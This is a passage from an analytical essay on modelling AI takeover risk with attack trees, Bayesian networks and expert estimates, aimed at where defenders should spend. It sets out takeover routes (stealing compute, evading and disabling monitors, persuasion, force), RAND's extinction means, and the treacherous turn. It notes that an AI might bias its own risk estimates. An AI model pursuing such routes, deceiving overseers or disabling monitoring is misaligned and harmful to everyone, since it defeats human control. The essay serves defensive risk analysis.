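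One partial remedy is to have two teams list routes separately and compare their lists. Suppose one team finds 20 routes, the other finds 15, and 10 appear on both lists. The first team found two-thirds of the second team's routes, so its 20 may be about two-thirds of all routes. That suggests a total of 30, of which the teams have found 25 between them. Ecologists estimate animal populations similarly, from the share of animals in a catch that they had already marked. The method doesn't show how likely each route is to work, and it will underestimate the total if both teams have the same blind spots. It also can't count plans that no human would think of, which are the ones the chess argument is about. Still, if the two lists hardly overlap, the tree is far from complete.

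### RAND's three ways to kill everyone

A study by the RAND Corporation, an American research organisation, shows how much can depend on the list of routes and the choice of root. Its report, *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, came out in 2025. Michael Vermeer, who led the work, describes it in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* He and two colleagues, an engineer and a mathematician, began with the hypothesis that nobody can describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat. They thought humans were too adaptable, numerous and widely dispersed. They then tried to prove themselves wrong by examining three means that an AI might use:

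- **Nuclear war.** Even if an AI launched all of the world's more than 12,000 warheads, some people would probably survive the explosions, the fallout and the nuclear winter.
- **Pathogens.** A disease that killed 99.99% of people would leave more than 800,000 alive, and a few thousand could be enough to revive the species. A combination of pathogens could probably come close to killing everyone it reached, but the AI would still have to deal with communities that isolated themselves.
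- **Climate change.** Ordinary warming wouldn't be enough, because people could move towards the poles. But a few hundred megatons of much more powerful greenhouse gases, less than the mass of plastic that people make each year, could leave nowhere habitable.

The team also identified four things that the AI would need, and concluded that its plan would fail without any one of them. Drawn as an attack tree, the study looks roughly like this:

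```
AI causes human extinction (AND)
|
+-- it adopts extinction as an objective
|
+-- it controls the physical systems that create the threat (OR)
|      +-- nuclear weapons
|      +-- pathogens
|      +-- powerful greenhouse gases
|
+-- it persuades humans to help and hides its actions for long enough
|
+-- it can carry on without humans to support it
```

Vermeer concludes that extinction would be very hard for an AI to bring about, though not impossible, which is more cautious than the opening hypothesis. The team considered pandemics a plausible extinction threat and found a quantity of gas that would be enough to cause extinction, so the main obstacle for those two means is carrying out the plan. Vermeer also thinks somebody could plausibly build an AI with all four capabilities, perhaps by accident. He opposes stopping AI development because people would lose its benefits to avoid a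 very uncertain catastrophe. He recommends fewer nuclear weapons, restrictions on the gases, better pandemic surveillance and research on AI safety.

Critics object that the list of three means is arbitrary because the team chose threats that people already worry about, and an advanced AI would have no reason to limit itself to those. This is the chess argument applied to a particular tree. It is a fair criticism of any claim that extinction is unlikely because three methods are difficult, but it is weaker against the four capabilities, since an unlisted weapon would presumably still need something to build and deliver it.

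Their other objection is that the study has the wrong root. Conquerors rarely kill everyone in the territory they want. In May 1940, German bombing killed about 1,150 people in Rotterdam, roughly 0.01% of the Dutch population, and the Netherlands surrendered. An AI that gained control of humanity in a similar way could then take as long as it liked to kill people, or make some of them do it. It might not need force if it could hire people or change what they believed.

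This exposes a route that RAND's three means don't cover, in which the AI takes control first and causes extinction later. Isolated communities are a serious obstacle to an AI that only releases a pathogen, but much less of one to an AI that has governed the planet for 50 years. Such an AI would no longer have to hide, but it would still need control of physical systems and would eventually have to manage without human workers.

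Rotterdam is weaker evidence about how easily an AI could gain lasting control. The bombing was only part of the reason the Dutch surrendered, because the German army was already in their country and had been fighting them for several days. The occupation ended in 1945, when other countries' armies drove the Germans out. An AI that took over the world would have no foreign armies left to drive it out, but it would first have to overcome them all. Changing the root to control removes the need to kill everyone and adds the need to stay in power, just as other changes of root add or remove stages.

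RAND's conclusion is narrower than its critics and some of its readers suggest. The study concerns human extinction, and Vermeer says the team set aside global catastrophes and societal collapse. It examines whether an AI could succeed if it tried, without estimating how likely it is to try. It therefore gives no estimate of the chance of takeover, and someone could accept all of it and still think takeover is likely. The team also did not test its conclusions in anything like a real contest. The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025) refers to "three simulations", but Vermeer describes three people analysing what each means of extinction would require.

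*Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025), a separate RAND study that Vermeer co-wrote, reports on loss-of-control exercises about a "robot insurgency". In the scenario, an AI controls robots, drones and the systems that run water and power supplies. The participants' priorities were rapid analysis of AI and cyber threats, more resilient infrastructure, and a detailed response plan drawn up before any crisis. All three could help against an attack nobody had foreseen, because none depends on knowing which route the AI will take.

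## Where should a defender spend a limited budget?

Response plans, resilient infrastructure and defences against particular routes all cost money. A defender who can't pay for everything could look for the cheapest way to stop every attack on the tree, or try to lower the chance of takeover as far as the budget allows.

The first approach is to choose the cheapest blocking set, which is a set of leaves that stops every attack if all of them fail. Schneier's rules for costs apply here with AND and OR swapped. At an OR-node, the defender has to close every route, so the costs add up. At an AND-node, closing one stage is enough, so the defender closes the cheapest.

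Suppose that the defender of the example tree could buy certain failure at these invented prices:

| Stage | Price of each leaf | Price of blocking the stage |
|---|---|---|
| C | c1: 2, c2: 3 | 5 |
| E | 8 | 8 |
| I | 12 | 12 |
| R | r1: 4, r2: 6, r3: 2 | 12 |

Node C is the cheapest to block, although nodes E and I have only one leaf each. If better monitoring tools halved the cost of blocking E to 4, E would become the best choice.

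Defenders can rarely be certain of blocking a step. More often they can make it harder, so they need to know how much a partial improvement at each leaf would lower the overall chance of takeover.

### Which leaf matters most?

Reliability engineers answer this with a measure named after the statistician Z. W. Birnbaum, who proposed it in the late 1960s. The Birnbaum importance of a leaf $x$ is the difference it makes to the root whether $x$ succeeds or fails:

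$$B(x) = P(\text{root} \mid x \text{ succeeds}) - P(\text{root} \mid x \text{ fails})$$

If the leaves are independent, this is also the change in the root's probability per unit change in the leaf's. In the example tree, the probability of takeover is 0.58 × 0.4 × 0.424 ≈ 0.098 if the AI is certain to evade detection (E = 1) and 0 if it is certain to be detected (E = 0). Lowering E by one percentage point therefore lowers the probability of takeover by about 0.1 percentage points.

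| Leaf | Chance of success (invented) | Birnbaum importance | Takeover if the defender halves this leaf (illustrative) |
|---|---|---|---|
| E: evade detection and shutdown | 0.3 | 0.098 | 1.5% |
| I: sustain power, hardware and labour | 0.4 | 0.074 | 1.5% |
| r1: cyber attack | 0.2 | 0.050 | 2.4% |
| r2: persuasion and politics | 0.2 | 0.050 | 2.4% |
| r3: physical force | 0.1 | 0.045 | 2.7% |
| c2: buy or rent compute | 0.4 | 0.036 | 2.2% |
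| c1: steal compute | 0.3 | 0.031 | 2.5% |

E and I rank first because every attack needs them. E ranks above I even though the AI is already less likely to succeed at it. A required stage's importance is the product of the AI's chances of success at the other stages, so strengthening the strongest barrier further ranks highest.

That ranking assumes that removing a percentage point costs the same at every leaf. If the same money would instead halve any leaf's probability, E and I are equally good targets, and c2 overtakes r1 because halving c2 removes 20 points while halving r1 removes only 10. So an analyst needs to know how much the money would lower each leaf's probability before using either column.

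### Four units of money

Suppose the defender has four units of money, and each unit halves the probability of one leaf. (This rate is invented, like the tree's other numbers.) Spending all four units on E lowers it from 30% to 1.9%, which cuts the illustrative chance of takeover sixteenfold, from 3.0% to about 0.2%. Any split of the four units between E and I reduces the chance of takeover by the same amount. Spending them all within C leaves that chance at 0.9% at best, and spending them all within R leaves it at 1.3% at best.

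The defender does much worse if R is the whole tree. The defender's best option is then to spend two units against cyber attack and two against persuasion, which lowers the AI's illustrative chance of success only from 42% to 19%. Cutting that chance sixteenfold would take 13 units, because money spent against one route doesn't make the other two less likely to succeed.

These figures might suggest putting everything into E. But the defender can't be sure that the money will work. A developer might buy four kinds of monitoring that all miss the same trick. Suppose that all the spending on a given stage has a 25% chance of being useless:

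| How the defender spends four units | Takeover if all spending works (illustrative) | Takeover with the 25% doubt (illustrative) |
|---|---|---|
| Four on E | 0.18% | 0.88% |
| Two on E and two on I, with independent failures | 0.18% | 0.56% |
| Two on E and two on I, which always fail together | 0.18% | 0.88% |
| One each on E, I, c2 and r1, with independent failures | 0.46% | 0.82% |

If the whole budget goes to E, most of the remaining risk comes from the case where the spending is useless. That case contributes 0.74 percentage points (a quarter of the original 3.0%), and more spending on E doesn't reduce it. If the budget is split between E and I, the risk stays at 3.0% only when both defences are useless, which happens one time in 16.

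The benefit of splitting the money depends on the two defences failing independently. If one mistake would defeat both, splitting achieves nothing. The budget can also be spread too widely, as the last row shows, because a unit spent on one of several routes buys less protection than a unit spent on E or I. With eight units instead of four, however, the best plan does include C, giving three units to E, three to I and one to each of the two routes under C.

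### What if the attacker moves to the softest route?

So far we have assumed that the AI tries every route. An AI that must commit to one route and can see the defences will choose the one the defender has neglected.

Take R alone again, with invented chances of 0.2, 0.2 and 0.1. Two units, one each on cyber attack and persuasion, bring all three routes to 0.1. The third and fourth units don't reduce the AI's best chance, because at least one route stays at 0.1. A fifth unit lets the defender bring all three down to 0.05. Against such an attacker, the defender should lower the easiest routes together and avoid spending on only some of them if it can't afford the rest. The AI can't avoid E and I by changing route, so halving E still halves its overall chance of takeover.

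Secrecy helps when the defender can't cover every route. Suppose a defender can fully protect only one of two equally good routes. If the AI sees which one is protected, it takes the other. If the defender chooses at random and hides the choice, the AI fails half the time.

Hirshleifer (1983), in *From weakest-link to best-shot*, studied goods that a community provides through voluntary effort. Under his weakest-link rule, the community gets only as much as its least diligent member provides, as when each person is responsible for one link of a chain. Under his best-shot rule, it gets the benefit of the single best effort. People tend to contribute too little to any shared good, but Hirshleifer found that this problem is milder under the weakest-link rule, and worse under the best-shot rule, than when everyone's efforts add up.

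Defenders face the weakest-link rule at an OR-node, where they have to block every route, and the best-shot rule at an AND-node, where blocking one stage is enough. If Hirshleifer's result carries over, separate organisations will neglect the required stages most. A government may rely on developers to catch a rogue AI, while developers rely on the government to keep power stations under human control. Each can reasonably hope the other's effort will be enough, even though money does the most good at these stages.

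Clark and Konrad (2007), in *Asymmetric Conflict*, modelled a defender who has to hold every front against an attacker who needs only one. When there are many fronts, the defender's payoff is zero even if they have an advantage at each one, and they sometimes surrender without a fight. A payoff of zero means the defence costs as much as they can expect to gain from it, though they may still win.

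This result resembles the weakest-link claim, and it fits R on its own. Across the example tree's four stages, though, the AI rather than the defender has to win every time, so the AI has the disadvantage that Clark and Konrad describe.

### Should the defender concentrate on one stage?

Kovenock and Roberson (2017), in *The Optimal Defense of Networks of Targets*, combined weakest-link and best-shot networks in one model. A weakest-link network falls if any of its targets falls, while a best-shot network falls only if all of them do. The attacker wins by bringing down any one network. Each side allocates its forces without seeing the other's allocation, and the side with more force at a target always wins it.

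In every equilibrium (a pair of strategies that neither side would want to change alone), the attacker strikes at most one network, chosen at random. It hits a single target in a weakest-link network but has to hit every target in a best-shot network. The defender guards at most one target in each best-shot network, also chosen at random. In a related model by Kovenock and Roberson (2015), the attacker strikes one random minimal set of nodes that disconnects a network, which resembles choosing one minimal attack.

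The 2017 model also measures how exposed the defender is. A weakest-link network with $n$ targets adds $n$ to the exposure, and a best-shot network adds only $1/n$. If $v_D$ and $v_A$ are the values that the defender and the attacker place on winning, the defender's relative strength is:

$$\alpha = \frac{v_D}{v_A \times \text{exposure}}$$

If $\alpha$ is below 1, the defender's expected payoff is zero, and with probability $1 - \alpha$ the defender doesn't defend at all.

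Kovenock and Roberson point out that the results still hold if the two sides swap roles, so the model applies to the example tree. The AI must win every stage, while the humans need to hold only one. To hold C they must win at both routes, and to hold R they must win at all three, so the AI's exposure is 1/2 + 1 + 1 + 1/3, or about 2.8. If both sides value winning equally, $\alpha$ is about 0.35, and the AI makes no attempt 65% of the time. The humans put all their effort into one stage chosen at random. They choose E and I 35% of the time each, C 18% and R 12%. These illustrative figures come from the tree's shape and the equal stakes, and don't use the invented leaf values.

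In the model, the defender therefore does best by concentrating on one stage, whereas spreading the budget was better in the example with a 25% doubt. The results differ because the model assumes that the side with more force always wins. A well-funded defence then never turns out to be useless, so defending a second stage as well would waste money, and the defender is protected by choosing the stage unpredictably. But a defence against AI may well turn out to be useless, and a monitoring system takes too long to build for a defender to switch stages at random. Spreading seems better for large investments, with random choice kept for things that can move quickly, such as inspections and audits.

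How many targets an attacker strikes also depends on whether greater force always wins or only improves the odds. In Clark and Konrad's model, a side's chance of winning a front equals its share of the effort spent there, and the attacker attacks every front. Kovenock and Roberson describe an experiment that tested both rules on human players. When greater force always won, more than 80% of attacks went to a single target, as predicted. When it only improved the odds, attackers struck every target less than 30% of the time and only one target almost 45% of the time.

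### Waiting to see what the attacker does

A defender who doesn't know which route is weakest could wait to see which one the attacker uses. Böhme and Moore (2010) call this the "iterated weakest link". In each round, the attacker uses the cheapest remaining attack, if it is profitable, and the defender can then block it. In their example, UK banks replaced signatures with PINs for card payments. Fraud in shops fell, but criminals moved to foreign cash machines and to purchases made without the card present. The banks had expected the first change but not the speed of the second.

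Their simulated defender faces 25 possible threats and has only a rough idea of how much each would cost the attacker. The table compares a defender who can invest only once with one who can add defences later:

| Uncertainty about the attacker's costs | Invest once: defences bought | Invest once: rounds with an attack | Add later: defences bought at the start | Add later: rounds with an attack |
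|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 11 | 0% | 11 | 0% |
| 1 | 12 | 2.4% | 9 | 6.1% |
| 4 | 0 | 100% | 7 | 15.7% |
| 8 | 0 | 100% | 3 | 32.7% |

At an uncertainty of 1, the defender who can wait suffers more attacks but gets a better return on security spending (53% instead of 31%), because less of the money goes on threats that never materialise. At an uncertainty of 4 or above, a defender with only one chance to invest spends nothing on security. Böhme and Moore conclude that tolerating some attacks can be rational.

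That conclusion doesn't apply to takeover itself. In Böhme and Moore's simulation, the defender of a million-dollar asset loses 25,000 dollars per attack, and so survives to learn from each one. After a successful takeover, nobody could add defences. Waiting makes sense only for early steps that people can observe and reverse, such as an AI renting a server without permission, and only if defenders notice and respond. E and I also need early investment because their defences take years to build. Böhme and Moore warn that their model counts only the defender's private losses, so a level of risk that suits a company may be too high for everyone else.

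### Putting the defences into the tree

A plain attack tree contains only the attacker's actions. According to the 2013 survey by Kordy and colleagues, the earliest "defense trees" added countermeasures at the leaves and were used to compare the defender's return on investment with the attacker's "return on attack". Attack–defence trees allow countermeasures at any node, as well as attacks on those countermeasures. A countered node succeeds if the original action works and the countermeasure doesn't.

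For example, an analyst could expand E so that monitoring counters the AI's attempt to hide, and the AI can respond by disabling the monitors:

$$E = \text{hide} \land \lnot(\text{monitor} \land \lnot\,\text{disable})$$

Here $\lnot$ means "not". Unlike the single leaf E, the expanded tree shows that money for monitoring is wasted unless some of it goes to protecting the monitors.

*Attack–Defense Trees and Two-Player Binary Zero-Sum Extensive Form Games Are Equivalent* (Kordy, Mauw and colleagues, 2010) proves that any attack–defense tree can be converted into a game in which two players take turns and exactly one wins, and any such game into a tree, without changing who has a winning strategy. The proof covers only who can win, not what winning costs.

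*Graph models for Cybersecurity* (2023) describes another variant, the attack–countermeasure tree, which has separate nodes for detecting an attack and for mitigating it. That separation would have been useful for OpenAI's June alert, which staff investigated without stopping the agents.

Copae, Soltani and Lopuhaä-Zwakenberg (2025), in *Attack-Defense Trees with Offensive and Defensive Attributes (with Appendix)*, give both sides costs. The defender moves first, and the attacker sees the defences and chooses the cheapest attack still available. In one example the attacker has two routes, costing 5 and 10. The defender can block the first for 4 and the second for 8:

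| Defender blocks | Defender pays | Attacker pays |
|---|---|---|
| Neither route | 0 | 5 |
| The cheaper attack | 4 | 10 |
| The dearer attack | 8 | 5 |
| Both routes | 12 | no attack possible |

Blocking only the more expensive attack costs 8 and gains nothing, since the attacker would never have used it. The other three rows form the "Pareto front", the options that no other option beats on both costs. A defender with a budget of 8 should spend 4 and keep the rest, or try to raise another 4.

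### How hard is it to find the best plan?

An analyst can find the cheapest attack in a single pass through a true tree, where every leaf has one parent. Once branches share leaves, finding even the smallest attack is NP-hard. Lopuhaä-Zwakenberg and colleagues prove this by showing that a fast method would also quickly decide whether a logical formula can be true, a problem known to be hard. Finding the smallest set of leaves that a defender must block to stop every attack is equally hard, because swapping AND and OR turns it into a search for a smallest attack.

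Even on a true tree, it can be hard to work out whether an attacker with a given budget can do at least a given amount of damage. *Cost-damage analysis of attack trees* (Lopuhaä-Zwakenberg and Stoelinga, 2023) proves that this problem is NP-complete, meaning that a proposed answer is easy to check but no known method finds one quickly in every case. The knapsack problem, which is to choose the most valuable set of items that fits a weight limit, is a special case.

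A defender choosing between all-or-nothing projects has a knapsack problem too. If each project multiplies the chance of takeover by some factor, the logarithms of those factors can be added, so they serve as the item values, and the budget is the weight limit. Copae and colleagues report that their methods can handle random trees of several hundred nodes, although computing time still grows exponentially in the worst cases. For takeover, the lack of reliable numbers is a much bigger obstacle than computing time.

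Lopuhaä-Zwakenberg and Stoelinga also count damage from attacks that never reach the root. In their example, the root is stopping a factory's production, and an intruder who breaks down the door but fails to bomb the robot still does 10,000 dollars of damage. An AI could similarly kill millions of people in a failed takeover. A defender who considers only the probability of reaching the root will give too little weight to the leaves that do the most damage when a takeover fails, especially physical force.

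### Which ways of hardening society help most?

People have proposed many ways to make society harder for a hostile AI to attack. Some act on a single route and others on a stage that every route shares. The table assigns some common proposals to the example tree and supposes that each one halves its main leaf:

| Proposal | Where it mainly acts | Takeover if it halves that leaf (illustrative) |
|---|---|---|
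| Better security for data centres | c1, one route | 2.5% |
| Identity checks on people who rent large amounts of computing power | c2, one route | 2.2% |
| Fixing flaws in critical software | r1, one route | 2.4% |
| Teaching officials and voters to resist manipulation by AI | r2, one route | 2.4% |
| Screening orders for synthetic DNA, and better pandemic surveillance | r3, one route | 2.7% |
| Monitoring AI systems, with the authority and practice to shut them down | E, shared by every route | 1.5% |
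| Keeping power and chip supplies dependent on people who can refuse to cooperate | I, shared by every route | 1.5% |

The last two do better because the AI can't avoid them by switching to another attack on this tree. A way around them that the tree omits would limit how much either could reduce the risk.

Many real measures affect several leaves at once. Fixing software flaws, for example, could also make compute harder to steal and monitoring harder to disable. If it halved c1, E and r1 together, the illustrative chance of takeover would fall to 1.0%, lower than if it halved E alone. A defender should therefore look for shared causes as well as shared stages.

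Other measures can help the AI. A more resilient electricity grid protects hospitals in a cyber attack, but it also keeps the AI's data centres running. Whether spending on the grid helps the defender depends on who controls it and whether they can still cut off particular customers. Automating power stations so that they need fewer staff could save money but also make I easier for an AI.

Route-specific measures may still deserve funding for other reasons. DNA screening and pandemic surveillance have the smallest effect in the table, but both also protect against human terrorists, and surveillance protects against natural outbreaks. Both would also matter far more in an attack tree whose goal was mass killing rather than takeover.

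The comparison also assumes that halving any leaf costs the same, but nobody knows the real costs. With these illustrative numbers, halving E lowers the chance of takeover about three times as much as halving r1, so halving E is the better purchase only if it costs less than about three times as much as halving r1. Compared with halving r3, the limit is between six and seven times. Monitoring every powerful AI system, with a working plan to shut each one down, could easily cost more than that. Keeping people in charge of power and chip supplies might cost more still, because companies and governments would have to keep giving up the savings from automation.

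## Can a takeover tree be filled in with real numbers?

Every probability in the example tree is invented. Real ones would require evidence of how often AI systems succeed at each step, and for most steps there are no cases to count. Researchers have had to rely on expert judgement and capability tests, mostly for harms that are easier to study than takeover. Developers have a practical reason to care, because the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI asks signatories with the most advanced models to model systemic risks using "state of the art" methods, without defining what those are.

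Barrett and Baum published ASI-PATH, their fault tree for a superintelligence catastrophe, without probabilities. They considered many of the values highly uncertain, and estimating them rigorously would have taken much more research. They thought the tree could still help people decide which early events to watch for and where to intervene, even without numbers. Despite the uncertainty, they named quantifying the tree as an important next task.

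### Two experts in one tree

In *Modeling and Interpreting Expert Disagreement About Artificial Superintelligence*, Baum, Barrett and Yampolskiy (2017) filled in numbers for three of ASI-PATH's six conditions. They wanted to see how much the risk depends on a dispute between Nick Bostrom and Ben Goertzel, two prominent writers on superintelligence.

Bostrom expects a "treacherous turn", in which a weak AI behaves well until it is strong enough to take control. Goertzel thinks that lying consistently is hard, so an AI less intelligent than people would give itself away first. Bostrom thinks it is very difficult to give an AI values that people would approve of, while Goertzel considers it only somewhat harder than teaching an AI other things. Bostrom expects an AI to protect whatever goals it has, because a future self with different goals wouldn't pursue the present ones. Goertzel suggests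 that superintelligent minds may converge on similar values, possibly ones that people could accept.

| What has to go wrong | Probability if Bostrom is right | Probability if Goertzel is right | Weight given to Bostrom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Containment fails | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| People fail to give the AI safe goals | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.3 |
| The AI doesn't make its own goals safe | 0.95 | 0.5 | 0.9 |
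| **All three** | **0.51** | **0.10** | |

Baum and colleagues chose these numbers to represent each expert's arguments; neither expert supplied them. They set the weights by how convincing they found Bostrom on each point. Averaging each row with those weights and multiplying the results gives 0.51 × 0.55 × 0.905, or about a 25% chance of catastrophe, compared with 26% under equal weights.

The table is more useful for showing where Bostrom and Goertzel disagree. Bostrom's total is about five times Goertzel's, and it would still be more than four times as high if they agreed about containment, because the other two rows differ by factors of 2.25 and 1.9. The treacherous turn is probably the most famous of the three ideas, but on these numbers it matters least to the dispute. That result depends on a choice by Baum and colleagues, who gave the treacherous turn a small effect because spotting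 bad values early is only one part of containment.

The calculation also treats the three disputes as independent. If instead one of the two men is right about all three, with either equally likely, the chance of catastrophe rises from 26% to 31%.

Baum and colleagues treated ASI-PATH's other three conditions as certain for convenience, which probably makes the 25% estimate too high. They say that some of their estimates could be wrong by several orders of magnitude, and that both experts could be mistaken. They found the details more informative than the totals. For example, strict confinement makes it harder for an AI to escape, but it could also give the AI fewer chances to learn human values. On their figures, lowering the chance of containment failure from 0.51 to 0.40 would achieve nothing if it raised the chance of unsafe goals from 0.55 to 0.70.

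### From a test score to a probability

Nuclear engineers use a more systematic method called probabilistic risk assessment. The US Reactor Safety Study of 1975 was the first to apply it on a large scale, using fault trees to estimate the chance of a catastrophic failure. The method works best when engineers can list the ways a machine might fail, which nobody can do for a general-purpose AI.

*Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) has assessors work through an AI system's capabilities, its knowledge, what it has access to and which parts of society it could affect. Assessors trace possible harms forward from the system and backward from the damage, then place each risk in a band and record their assumptions. Bands reflect the uncertainty better than precise figures when evidence is thin, but multiplying them through a tree widens that uncertainty.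 If an analyst can only place the probability of each of four stages within a tenfold range, the product could lie anywhere in a 10,000-fold range.

The non-profit SaferAI calculates probabilities for crime and espionage, but not for takeover. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, model nine kinds of cyber attack by people who use AI. They considered full attack trees but rejected them because a tree describes one network, and they wanted results for thousands. Data about individual networks is also scarce, and experts would have had to estimate too many values to be practical.

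Their models are actually shallow trees, however. They start from MITRE ATT&CK, a catalogue that sorts hackers' methods into 14 "tactics", such as getting into a network or moving around inside it. An attack succeeds only if every relevant tactic does, so the top node is an AND. Some tactics have alternative techniques below them, joined by OR if attackers can try them all or by CHOICE if they must pick one.

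For a ransomware gang that attacks a small company, the calculation goes like this:

1. Analysts use incident data and expert review to estimate how often the gang would succeed at each tactic without AI.
2. They rank the tasks in two hacking tests by difficulty. Cybench has 40 puzzles, which they rank by how long the fastest human team took. BountyBench has 40 real software flaws. An AI's score is the hardest task it can complete.
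3. Cybersecurity experts suppose that the gang has an AI with a given score. They estimate its chance at each tactic, given success at the previous one, and add the lowest and highest values they find plausible. After discussing their answers, they estimate again.
4. A computer turns each answer into a probability distribution. It picks an expert at random, draws a value from each of that expert's distributions and multiplies them. Many repetitions give a range for the whole attack.

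To estimate yearly damage, the model then multiplies by the number of gangs, the attempts each one makes and the loss from each successful attack.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that an attack needs three tactics to succeed, and that AI raises the gang's chances from 0.2 to 0.3 on the first, from 0.5 to 0.6 on the second and from 0.6 to 0.7 on the third. The chance that the whole attack works more than doubles, from 6% to 12.6%, even though no single tactic's chance rises by more than half.

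Step 3 may have a weakness. The chain rule needs the chance of each step given success at all the earlier ones. Murray and colleagues argue that considering only the step just before is enough, because an attack needs every tactic. This works if the experts imagine a gang that has already succeeded at every earlier step. If they don't, the overall estimate can be too low. In the invented four-step example where the AI may outclass the defences, reusing the second step's 0.70 for the third and fourth steps gives 10.3% for all four, while the correct answer is 16.4%. Murray and colleagues capture part of this dependence by linking every estimate to a test score.

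Nine of the 43 experts approached took part, and they worked on only the ransomware scenario. One gave a value that was a third of the figure without AI. Another gave the same answer for every task, from the easiest to the hardest. The experts disagreed much more about quantities, such as the number of attackers, than about probabilities, perhaps only because a probability can't exceed 1.

That one scenario required 50 estimates from each expert in each round. To cover all nine, the team had Claude Sonnet 4.5 play five imaginary experts. For the ransomware scenario, the model's probabilities were within 6% of the human ones on average, but its quantities were up to 70% lower. The human estimates of the total increase in risk could be more than ten times as high as the model's. The simulated experts also sometimes estimated that a more capable AI would help criminals less than a less capable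 one. Murray and colleagues call their results illustrative and advise against using the exact numbers for decisions.

A takeover tree would be harder to fill in this way. Criminals attack companies every day, which gives experts a record to start from, but nobody has a success rate for takeovers without AI. Experts could at least estimate C from how often an AI that passes a given replication test would get past a real cloud provider's checks, but for I they would have neither a test score nor a past case.

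### What 22 experts left open

*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) draws on a workshop with 22 experts. It covers the misuse of AI for cyber attacks and for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and some kinds of loss of control. Jackson, Raman and colleagues compare SaferAI's approach with a Bayesian network approach that some of them proposed earlier.

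A Bayesian network is a diagram with arrows from causes to effects. Each node has a table that gives its probability for every combination of states of its direct causes. An AND-node is a simple case, with a 1 in the table where every child succeeds and a 0 everywhere else. A network can also include a common cause, such as "the AI outclasses the defences", with an arrow to every leaf. The version of the example tree that gave an illustrative 8.4% was a small Bayesian network.

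The network also lets evidence about one step change the estimates for others. If the AI in the invented four-step example fails a realistic test of one step, its chance of succeeding at each of the others falls from 30% to 13%. Researchers could in principle use replication tests, which mostly concern C, to learn something about R. How much they learned would depend on how strongly the two are linked, which they would also have to estimate.

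These networks have their own drawbacks. A node with ten yes-or-no causes needs a table with 1,024 rows. A standard network also can't contain loops, so it can't directly represent defenders and attackers who keep responding to each other.

SaferAI's models are technically Bayesian networks too, and the two proposals differ mainly in purpose. SaferAI models one kind of attack step by step, which helps defenders find the steps most worth blocking. The other proposal models the wider system, including its defences, to estimate whether a threat has crossed a level that should trigger a response such as a pause or an audit. Jackson and colleagues don't favour either one. Many participants expected the field to need several models, partly because a model built for one purpose may give distorted results when used for the other.

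The workshop left open basic questions about how to structure these models, including when to use fault trees, Bayesian networks or something else. Most current models assume that their inputs are independent. Jackson and colleagues say this is rarely justified, since an AI that is good at writing malware is probably also good at avoiding detection. But modelling every dependence between inputs quickly becomes impractical, as even the example tree's seven leaves form 21 pairs. There is also no shared catalogue of steps for loss of control like MITRE ATT&CK, so two teams could divide the same takeover in ways that are hard to compare.

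It is also unclear whose estimates to use. Few people understand both AI and a field such as network security. Generalist forecasters with good records might help, but nobody knows how well they would do on such technical questions. Simulated experts are cheap, but they are the same kind of system as the one being assessed, and Jackson and colleagues warn that more capable models might bias their answers strategically. That worry is much more serious for takeover than for ransomware, because a misaligned AI asked to estimate its own chance of taking over would have a reason to give a low number.

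Validation may be the hardest problem. Insurers can check a flood model against past floods, but only a takeover could fully test a takeover model, and the model is meant to help prevent one. Participants suggested testing the model's parts instead. For example, researchers can check the estimate for one step with an uplift study, which measures how much better novices do at a task with AI help.

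Analysts can also change one input at a time to see which ones matter. In the example tree, doubling r3 raises the illustrative chance of takeover only from 3.0% to 3.4%, while doubling E raises it to 5.9%. Better evidence about E is therefore more useful than better evidence about r3. A model can pass such checks and still be wrong, because the checks show only how it responds to its inputs.

### How errors grow

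Suppose that each of the four stage estimates in the example tree is typically off by a factor of two, as likely too high as too low, and that the errors are independent. Some of them will cancel, so the product is typically off by a factor of four, not sixteen. For $n$ stages that are each typically off by a factor of $k$:

$$\text{independent errors: } k^{\sqrt{n}} \qquad\qquad \text{errors in the same direction: } k^{n}$$

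The square root appears because multiplying numbers adds their logarithms, and $n$ independent errors of equal size typically add up to $\sqrt{n}$ times one of them. The example tree's 3.0% could then easily be 0.7% or 12%, and the true value would fall outside that range about one time in three.

Errors in the same direction are worse, and they are plausible, because an analyst who underestimates AI in general will underestimate it at every stage. If all four estimates are twice as high as they should be, the true chance of takeover is about 0.2%. If they are all too low by half, it is about 41%. (Multiplying 3.0% by sixteen gives 47%, but C is already 58% and can't double.)

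Large errors also pull up the average. If 0.7% and 12% are equally likely, the average chance of takeover is about 6%, twice the middle estimate. Experts tend to report the value they find most likely, which can be well below their average when high values are possible, so Murray and colleagues fit a distribution to each answer before combining them.

Adding detail to the tree helps only if people can estimate the parts much more accurately than the whole. Suppose an analyst's estimate for I is typically off by a factor of two, and he divides I into four required parts. To improve on his original estimate, he has to estimate each part to within a factor of about 1.4 if the errors are independent, or about 1.2 if they are all in the same direction. That accuracy might be possible for the life of a solar panel, but it is hard to imagine for how willing power-station crews would be to obey an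 AI.

### Are chains of events the wrong picture?

Some safety engineers object to using a tree at all, whatever numbers it contains. Nancy Leveson, who co-ran the experiment on programmers' shared mistakes, developed an alternative called STAMP (System-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes). It treats an accident as a failure of control rather than the last event in a chain. A controller gives instructions, something carries them out, and sensors report the results. The controller chooses its next instruction based on its model of the situation, which may be wrong.

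The matching method is System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA). Analysts list the losses they want to prevent and draw the control loops. For each instruction a controller can give, they ask when giving, withholding or mistiming it would be dangerous. Then they look for reasons the controller might do so.

Steve Barrett (not the Anthony Barrett of ASI-PATH), Bruvere and colleagues apply this method to AI in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025). They argue that older methods work well when a broken part causes an accident, but that a system containing AI can become dangerous while every part works as intended.

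In the case of OpenAI's June alert, for example, the monitoring tool worked but nobody stopped the test. The example tree covers this with one leaf, E, which doesn't show why nobody acted. An analyst who drew the control loop would ask what the staff believed, what they needed to know and who could order a stop. The method also suits a gradual takeover, in which no single event causes the loss of control.

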